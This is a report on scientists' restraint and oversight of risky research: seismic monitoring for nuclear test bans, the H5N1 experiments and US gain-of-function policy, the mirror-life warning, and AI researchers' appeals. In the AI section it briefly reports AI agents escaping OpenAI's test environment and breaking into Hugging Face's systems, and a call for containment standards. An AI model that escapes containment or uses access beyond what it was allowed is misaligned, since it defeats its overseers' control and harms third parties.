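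Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted a test ban, and the article is openly partisan. But a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, supported its main charge. In 1988 he wrote that opponents of a ban liked a rival measuring method, CORRTEX, because of its limitations. CORRTEX used a cable in a hole beside the bomb, so it could measure a test only with the host's cooperation and could not detect secret ones. When Soviet scientists watched it measure an American test that year, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140.

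The NRDC had meanwhile approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and in May 1986 the two agreed to put three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists were to help choose locations for stations near the American test site in Nevada. American seismologists installed the first instruments in Kazakhstan that July. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that Thomas Cochran of the NRDC hoped to show that countries could monitor a test ban this way.

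At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. The Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, which gave it a strong political reason to welcome the visitors. The Reagan administration refused to suspend American tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987. Later that year the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American-run stations in the Soviet Union, even as officials complained that seismologists had no data from there.

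The project showed that Moscow would allow foreign instruments close to its most secret explosions, which few people had expected in the 1970s. It did not stop either country from testing. American universities then negotiated a larger network, which by 1993 had 11 working stations in the former Soviet Union and seven more on the way.

Testing ended for other reasons. After two Soviet tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas in 1989, a protest movement grew there. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990, and Kazakhstan closed its test site in 1991. The US Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, when the Cold War was over and it was harder to argue that the country needed new warheads.

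### The treaty of 1996

Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) from January 1994 until August 1996. Their conference could act only by consensus, and India blocked the text. Supporters then took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes this unusual ending. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small.

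Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, and more than 90 per cent are already working.

| Type | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | 50 primary stations send data on ground movement continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones send it on request |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Detect very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Detect sound in the oceans |
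| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Collect radioactive particles, and in some places gases |
| Laboratories | 16 | Analyse samples from the radionuclide stations |

The system has 170 seismic stations, coincidentally the same as the number of land posts in the largest version of the 1958 Geneva network. Richards and Zavales expected the 50 primary stations alone to detect more than American experts had thought all 170 posts could. They thought the Geneva network, if built, would have been about ten times more sensitive than the United States was then asking for.

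North Korea's nuclear tests have been the system's only real trial. The stations detected all six between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which yielded less than a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. Seismic waves showed that the events were explosions, and after some of them other stations detected radioactive gas, which confirmed that those explosions were nuclear. This is a good record, although North Korea announced its tests and had no reason to muffle them.

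The treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear weapons or reactors in the 1990s, and only 35 of those ratifications are now in place. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* lists the other countries. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999.

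Governments have found it easier to share seismic data than to accept a legal ban. Russia, for example, has kept running the system's 32 facilities on its territory and sending their data to the treaty organisation in Vienna, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

### The alleged Chinese test

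In 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing to keep up with Russia and China, which he accused of testing secretly. Both countries denied it. In February 2026 American officials gave details of one alleged test, at China's Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else and claimed that China had muffled it in a large underground chamber.

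The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reported Floyd's reply that the station had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The monitoring system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far weaker. Floyd said nobody could be confident of their cause from these data alone. China called the US accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

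The formula for the old Soviet site in Kazakhstan gives a yield of only about five tonnes for magnitude 2.75. If muffling made the explosion look a tenth of its real size, as Berkner's panel thought possible, the true yield would be about 50 tonnes. Both numbers are very rough, since the formula is based on much larger explosions at a different site. Still, they suggest that the dispute concerns a far smaller explosion than any the negotiators of 1958 hoped to identify.

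The American case may rest partly on secret intelligence, so it could be stronger than the seismic record, but Floyd's caution seems right on the public evidence. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that American officials raised their suspicions in confidential talks with China. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reported that the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect muffled tests.

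Better instruments might eventually show what happened at Lop Nor. Inspectors could also look for tunnels, drilling and radioactive gas at the site, but the test ban treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Even if a test were confirmed, people could still disagree about how much one of that size matters. It would break the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, but someone who mainly wants to stop countries from developing large new warheads might worry about it much less.

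## The bird flu experiments and the US biosecurity board

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. Nearly all of them had caught it from birds, because the virus did not spread easily between people. That year two laboratories reported altered versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had helped fund both projects.

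The two groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in the virus should alarm health officials. Critics feared that one of the new viruses might escape or that someone might use the published papers to make another.

### A board that could only advise

The United States already had an advisory body for such cases, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In a 2004 report, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special review and proposed a national board of scientists and security experts. The government set up the board the same year, with up to 25 voting members and an office inside NIH.

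The board could only make recommendations. It could not stop an experiment, make a journal cut material from a paper or give orders to a foreign laboratory, and it examined particular papers only when officials asked. In 2005 they asked it about the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. The board supported publishing the work, but by then scientists had already made the virus.

### From withholding to publication

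Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. That autumn the government asked the board to review both papers. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

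Nobody found a workable way to show a paper to some foreign scientists and not to others, and officials had no established procedure for doing so. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, by the researcher Sam Weiss Evans in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a 1985 presidential directive that left basic research free of security controls unless the government classified it.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They extended it to give people time to discuss the risks, and Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it ended in January 2013. Like Berg's group in 1974, the researchers were pausing their own work, but Berg's group had acted before most of the experiments took place.

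In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu researchers. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied samples of the virus, and would struggle to monitor it for dangerous changes without knowing what to look for.

The biosecurity board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. By then Fouchier had made it clear that ferrets did not die after catching his virus through the air, contrary to what many people had supposed. The members present unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. The Dutch government, which the board could not overrule, made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

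### From review to prohibition

On the day the board reconvened, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Further rules followed in February 2013, including a special review for new H5N1 projects. But accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, some involving anthrax and H5N1, renewed doubts that even the best facilities were safe. That October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted in mammals.

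The pause lasted until December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, then began reviewing proposals for work likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen" before funding them. The NIH institute that wanted to fund such a project had to refer it to a departmental committee. By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects, including further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

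After COVID-19, many people wanted stricter rules. NIH had funded studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic, but NIH staff had decided the work did not need the committee's review. In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that required special review for more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

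The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) explains that in June NIH announced it would end or suspend funding for the dangerous kind, which NIH defined as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

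The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It keeps the 2012 policy's seven kinds of dangerous effect almost unchanged but replaces the list of 15 agents with any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or the environment. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at one of the seven effects, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

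Agencies may still fund work that only might produce one of these effects, but it has to pass several checks first.

1. The scientist declares in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy, and the institution certifies the declaration.
2. A panel of at least five experts at the institution works with the scientist on an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for avoiding the prohibited results.
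3. A single national review body, drawn from science, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and other fields, makes a recommendation to the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly does raise concern must stop the work and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over violations.

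The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to ban it. The policy also permits purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved.

Parts of the system did not yet exist when the policy appeared. Agencies had 90 days to create the review body. The policy sets the deadline for their own guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research that NIH had already flagged was to remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist in November 2026, around the 120-day deadline, and mentioned no NIH guidance for carrying it out. NIH has also proposed a general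 biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date from 1976.

The original biosecurity board seems to still exist formally. The health department closed 75 of its advisory committees in 2025, and Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* does not list the board among those closed. But the new policy assigns the review of individual projects to the new body.

### Why the board achieved so little

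NIH had a conflict of interest because it had paid for both H5N1 studies and ran the board's office. Ten days after the board advised the journals to withhold details, NIH's leaders defended the experiments in a *Washington Post* article headlined "A flu risk worth taking". The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *The Fauci factor* that no virologist could then express an opinion either way, and complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, said afterwards that NIH had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication.

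But in December the same board, housed in the same agency, had unanimously recommended withholding details. The conflict of interest therefore cannot fully explain the reversal, though Osterholm's complaint suggests it may have contributed. The conflict matters more after 2017, when officials at the funding institute decided which of their own projects the departmental committee would see.

The experts also disagreed about the danger. Some pointed to the high death rate among confirmed H5N1 cases, while others replied that doctors had probably missed many mild infections. Nobody could tell whether a virus that spread between ferrets would spread between people. The benefits were also in dispute. Supporters expected health officials to look for the same mutations in birds, but critics doubted that surveillance in the affected countries was fast enough for this to help. These disagreements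 help to explain the split vote, but not why the unanimous advice of December also had little effect.

The review's late timing explains that better. When the board first saw the papers, the viruses already existed, and the editors, their reviewers and Fouchier's audience in Malta knew at least part of the results. The only question left was how much to print. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the workshop recorded by the National Academies that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, and that if a problem gets that far, earlier oversight must have failed. Other participants noted that scientists now often post papers online before any journal has reviewed them, which makes that last check even weaker.

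The 2017 process examined projects before they received funding, but that alone did not solve the problem. Only three projects reached the committee in about five years. Few scientists may have proposed such work, or NIH staff may have read the definition narrowly, as critics say they did with the Wuhan studies. The committee worked largely in secret, so outsiders could not easily find out which explanation was right.

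The 2026 policy addresses the timing of reviews but only partly addresses the conflict of interest. Funding agencies set up the "independent third-party" body, and its recommendation does not bind them. Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work. The audits are probably the most useful addition, because for the first time the reviewers can look for projects that nobody referred to them.

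### Virologists and their critics

Many microbiologists think the new rules will make the country less safe. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports strong oversight but says the policy defines the prohibited research so broadly that it will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning work that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

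Critics of the research reply that virologists had more than a decade to police it and did not. In another essay, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and says that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also argues that the H5N1 studies could not have predicted the next pandemic, since it came from a coronavirus. This is a fair reply to anyone who promised predictions, but it does not show that the findings would be useless if H5N1 began to spread between people.

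The two sides have more trouble with the many experiments less alarming than those of 2011. In 2022 scientists at Boston University altered the COVID virus and tested it on mice. Headlines described a deadly new strain, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The altered virus was less lethal than the original, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The result reassured people, but the scientists could not have been sure of it beforehand, and the university and NIH disagreed about whether the experiment had needed approval.

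The new policy may not settle such disputes. It bans work with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result but permits work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one after review, so much depends on how reviewers distinguish the two. A government summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the policy as a single, clear standard. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who wants tighter control, as saying that officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He seems to be right, at least until the agencies explain how they will apply the definitions.

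### What the rules leave out

Evans criticised the American approach in 2022 for a different reason. He argued that the rules cover the content of research, mainly work on known pathogens, and neglect the social setting in which scientists choose their questions. His example was a drug company whose researchers used AI to predict which molecules would be toxic. When a security conference invited them to discuss misuse, they used the AI to look for toxic molecules and in less than six hours had 40,000 that were probably lethal. The researchers had not thought about misuse before the invitation, and a list of dangerous microbes would not have prompted them to.

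Evans therefore wants everyone to treat all research as dual use and to think about security from the start. He would train students to do this and add social scientists and security experts to the panels that review grants. He accepts that lists remain essential for known threats, but he expects new ones to appear where nobody is looking for them.

This is a good criticism of the lists, but it fits the H5N1 dispute less well. Everyone involved knew H5N1 was dangerous, and Fouchier and Kawaoka believed their experiments would help protect people from it. More training would probably not have changed their minds. Evans's point about incentives is more relevant, because scientists build careers on striking results and gain little by deciding not to do an experiment.

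The 2026 policy moves a little towards his position. It drops the list of agents, requires annual training and encourages institutions to put local residents on their review panels. But it relies heavily on declarations and penalties, a form of compliance that he considers inadequate for unfamiliar threats. Scientists can avoid months of review by not declaring a possible danger, and they risk a penalty only if someone notices.

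## Mirror life and the biologists who gave it up

The US biosecurity board first saw the H5N1 papers when the altered viruses already existed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror bacteria, tried to stop their creation before anyone was able to make them. These dangerous bacteria would consist entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

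Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality, and Louis Pasteur first demonstrated it in 1848. Life almost always uses only one form of each molecule, and nobody knows why. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars.

Biological molecules recognise each other by shape, so a molecule of the wrong form fits poorly, like a left hand in a right-hand glove. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot use as food. Someone once patented it as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to make.

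Mirror life could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. A laboratory might one day build it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that a mirror bacterium would grow as well as its natural counterpart if it had food it could use, but that its natural enemies might not recognise it. Immune systems rely heavily on shape to detect bacteria, and in experiments mirror proteins have not reliably provoked antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics would probably fail.

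The bacterium could not use many of the nutrients that natural bacteria live on. Adamala and colleagues think it could still find enough nutrients that have no handedness, both outdoors and inside animals. In the worst case, which they could not rule out, mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

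### How the builders changed their minds

Building mirror cells was a respectable research goal until recently. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the first author of the warning, co-led such a project.

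The danger was easy to miss because the relevant knowledge was spread across different fields. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a 2019 meeting in Virginia of synthetic biologists who did not realise how fast the technology was advancing. John Glass, who later signed the warning, says that chemists and biologists working on parts of the problem were largely unaware of each other's progress. The group that wrote the warning brought them together with immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists.

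Most of the group was sceptical at first. David Relman, a co-author, recalled in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that they spent several years hoping to find "a fatal flaw in our logic" but could not. Adamala gave up her own attempt before the warning appeared. "We should not be making mirror life," she said in The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

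The group published a few-page article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years.

The group did not think containment would be enough. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, much as the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 required weakened bacteria. But the bacterium might lose this dependence as it evolved, or someone could remove it on purpose. Medicines might protect some people, but according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), protecting every threatened species would probably be impossible.

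### What to stop and what to keep

Adamala and colleagues did not ask for a halt to all research on mirror molecules.

| Work | Their recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research that aims to create a mirror organism | Do not permit or fund it, even with built-in safety features |
| A complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent anyone from making either |
| Sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring them |
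| Individual mirror molecules for medicine and research | No new restrictions |
| Most research on synthetic cells of natural handedness | Continue |
| Ways to detect mirror bacteria or defend against them | Consider studying them openly and internationally, without making the bacteria |

The biologists want to keep mirror molecules because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, so a drug made from them can last longer. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. Unlike a mirror organism, a single molecule cannot multiply or evolve.

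Scientists disagree about the steps between a useful mirror molecule and a living mirror cell, especially about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs much more efficiently than chemists can, but it might also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists regard building one as a line nobody should cross. Andrew Ellington said it might be such a line at a September 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). At the same workshop, Joel Schneider noted that large technical hurdles may still separate a mirror ribosome from a living mirror organism.

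Research on ordinary synthetic cells raises the same difficulty, because a method for building a natural cell from scratch could later be used to build a mirror one. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a cell-like system, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It had natural handedness, so the 2024 recommendations would allow it. The Straits Times article, whose authors helped host a meeting on mirror life in Singapore, suggests watching research more closely as it approaches a self-replicating mirror organism, rather than setting one permanent limit. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which experiments are close enough to stop.

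### From a warning to a funding ban

At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. More than a hundred scientists discussed the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that summer. Further meetings took place in Manchester and then in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

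International bodies then took up the warning. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" in a brief and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium, but neither body can bind governments or laboratories.

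These statements are less independent than they look. Eleven of the people who wrote the *Science* article made up the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that helped to convene the international meetings and asked the National Academies to hold the 2025 workshop. WHO's account relies heavily on the original article. The National Academies also published a consensus report, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), which includes a mirror microbe among its eight case studies. Adamala sat on the committee that wrote it. This overlap doesn't make the warning wrong, and it would be odd to exclude the people who know most about the subject. But the growing list of institutions mostly shows that the argument has spread, not that each institution has tested it independently.

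The clearest binding rule so far is the U.S. Government's policy of July 2026, which counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research that federal agencies may not fund. An institution with federal life-science money must also report privately funded research of this kind every year. The policy "strongly" encourages the institution to stop such work but does not require it to. A private laboratory without federal money has no duty to report. The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes, so it leaves the most disputed step to reviewers.

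The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but no global treaty forbids making one for research. Where the American funding rule doesn't apply, a norm restrains most scientists. The main evidence that they follow it is that Adamala's co-authors know of nobody who still aims to make a mirror bacterium.

According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND proposed in 2026 that the United States work with China from the start, avoid secrecy, and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Such a promise makes more sense for mirror life than for a bomb, because a country that released mirror bacteria would endanger itself too. RAND also warns against waiting to adapt the rules as the science develops, because there may be few reliable signs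 that someone is close to creating mirror life, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), a second RAND publication, appeared on 17 November and explains the science to officials who have never heard of it. Co-author Matthew Nicotra also signed the 2024 warning.

### The sceptics

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), one expert answered "Not at all", because nobody has come close to making mirror life. But the warning was to act before anyone comes close, so this objection does not answer it.

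Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, made a better objection. He accepts that a mirror bacterium might in principle evade recognition, but says nobody knows whether one would be stable or able to compete outside carefully controlled conditions. Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that significant evidence about the threat was missing and that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism altogether. One thought it too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Even Michael Kay, who co-wrote the warning, said in a statement reported by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate.

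Restrictions could also hold back useful work. If governments prohibited making mirror ribosomes, drug developers would lose a possible way to manufacture mirror proteins cheaply. Banning work at an earlier stage could obstruct research on synthetic cells, which may teach biologists a good deal about how life works. Funders who do not want to argue about definitions might avoid the whole area. Yizhi Cai, another author, tried to prevent this when he told the University of Manchester that the group did not recommend restricting mirror-image DNA and proteins.

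The main reply to the sceptics is that building a mirror organism could do irreversible damage if they are wrong, while forgoing it would lose science little if they are right. The organism has few foreseeable uses, since chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. This argument is strong against making the organism itself but weaker against making a mirror ribosome, which could be useful and is not alive.

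The scientists say that compelling evidence of safety would change their minds, but the most direct test would be to create a mirror bacterium, which they oppose. Part of the question can be studied safely. As workshop participants suggested, immunologists could expose animals or laboratory-grown tissue to individual mirror molecules and measure the immune response. A strong response would weaken the case for alarm, though it would provide little evidence about how a mirror bacterium would fare in soil or the sea.

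Regulators have a separate problem with organisms that fit none of their categories. Tucholski (2026) argues that synthetic cells show the limits of rules based on particular organisms or genetic sequences, and that regulators should look more at what a system can do. A mirror version of a harmless gut bacterium, for instance, would not have been on the list of 15 agents and toxins in the American rules of 2012.

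### Five conditions for restraint

A column in the Indian newspaper Mint in May 2026 tried to explain why the biologists' restraint had held, and named five conditions.

1. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable.
2. No commercial capital had gone into the dangerous capability.
3. The community was small enough to coordinate.
4. No state had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
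5. The pioneers were open to persuasion and abandoned their own work.

The columnist, a lawyer, suggests that some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life if any one of these conditions had been missing. He thinks AI meets none of them.

The third and fifth conditions fit the facts well, since few groups had the goal and some of their leaders wrote the warning. The first is slightly oversimplified. The scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria seem to have agreed, but the workshop showed that some experts in neighbouring fields did not accept the threat assessment. The fourth may also be less certain than the column implies. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2025 that both China and the European Union had expressed interest in mirror-life research, although it could not verify how much they had spent.

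The column also leaves out how little the biologists had to give up. When Berg's group called for a pause in 1974, other scientists were ready to do the experiments at once. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in 2024, and the most plausible practical reason for wanting one was to manufacture mirror molecules, which could be done with chemistry instead. This may explain the biologists' restraint as much as any of the five conditions. Because all five were present in this single case, nobody can tell from it which were necessary.

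The second condition could fail first. A company that wanted to make mirror proteins cheaply would have good reason to build a mirror ribosome, and scientists have not agreed on whether to stop such work.

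## AI scientists as advisers and petitioners

The biologists who warned about mirror life had little to give up, whereas scientists who warn about AI want to slow a technology that more than a billion people use every week and that some of these scientists helped to invent. They have made public appeals for action and written assessments of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, chairs one international assessment, co-chairs another and regularly signs appeals.

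### The appeals of 2017 and 2023

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They agreed on 23 voluntary principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Under the principles, researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, developers should cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety, and AI systems that can improve themselves should face strict controls. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

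Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call many of the principles vague and inconsistent. The privacy principle, for instance, covers data that people generate but not data that companies collect about them. They also argue that this kind of meeting helps industry keep control of the rules. The vagueness probably mattered more, because no official could have checked whether a company was aiming for beneficial intelligence. The biologists' advice of 1975, by contrast, was specific enough for NIH to enforce.

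In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute published an open letter with a much more definite request. The signatories, including Bengio, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. No government did, and the leading companies kept developing larger models. However, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law cited the letter when they called for an international summit. Unlike Berg's group in 1974, most of the signatories were not doing the work they wanted to stop, and the companies doing it had to consider their rivals.

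That May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no specific measures, which is probably why so many people could sign. The following week Britain announced a summit on AI safety, held that November at Bletchley Park, though the government may have been planning one anyway. Governments had good reason to prefer a summit to a pause, which would have required them to stop some of the world's richest companies.

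### The appeals of 2026

On 28 September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper with several scientists from AI companies. The co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research institute GovAI, explains their reasoning. Only thousands of people now do the research behind the most capable AI models. If AI could do that research, a company could run many copies at once, the equivalent of adding millions of researchers. These copies would help build better systems, which would be better still at research, and years of progress might take only months. GovAI does not claim this will happen. A shortage of computing power, diminishing returns or the time it takes to train a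 model could slow the process.

The paper makes three sets of requests to governments. The first is to find out how much AI research is done by AI, for example by placing auditors inside companies and requiring regular reports. The second is to develop ways to slow the process if necessary, such as safety conditions for further development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and international agreements with verification tools ready in advance. The third is to prepare for the effects, with emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological incidents, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI.

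This is easier to support than the 2023 letter because it is mostly a request for the ability to slow down later. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had made a similar request to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But people who agree that this ability should exist may still disagree about when to use it.

In an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, dated 8 October 2026, Bengio wrote that those who truly put safety first should leave the companies building the most capable models. This step required no government action. He said he was not judging people who stayed, and accepted that they had information and resources that outsiders lacked. He admitted that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

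One objection is that if the most worried researchers leave, people who worry less will run the companies. Bengio replies that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He also has an interest in where these researchers go, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it needed people like them. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

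Five days later more than 400 scientists, again including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower proposal. They were responding to an incident in July, when AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scientists wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to record every containment failure, with the reports eventually made public. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a "technology stability board" that would also collect incident reports. The board, so far only a suggestion, would go further than the scientists' proposal by regulating the testing and release of models.

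### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that met at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, which Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report states that the advisers and outside reviewers comment on drafts, but the experts who write it have full discretion over its content. Australia nominated a research director from its national science agency, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

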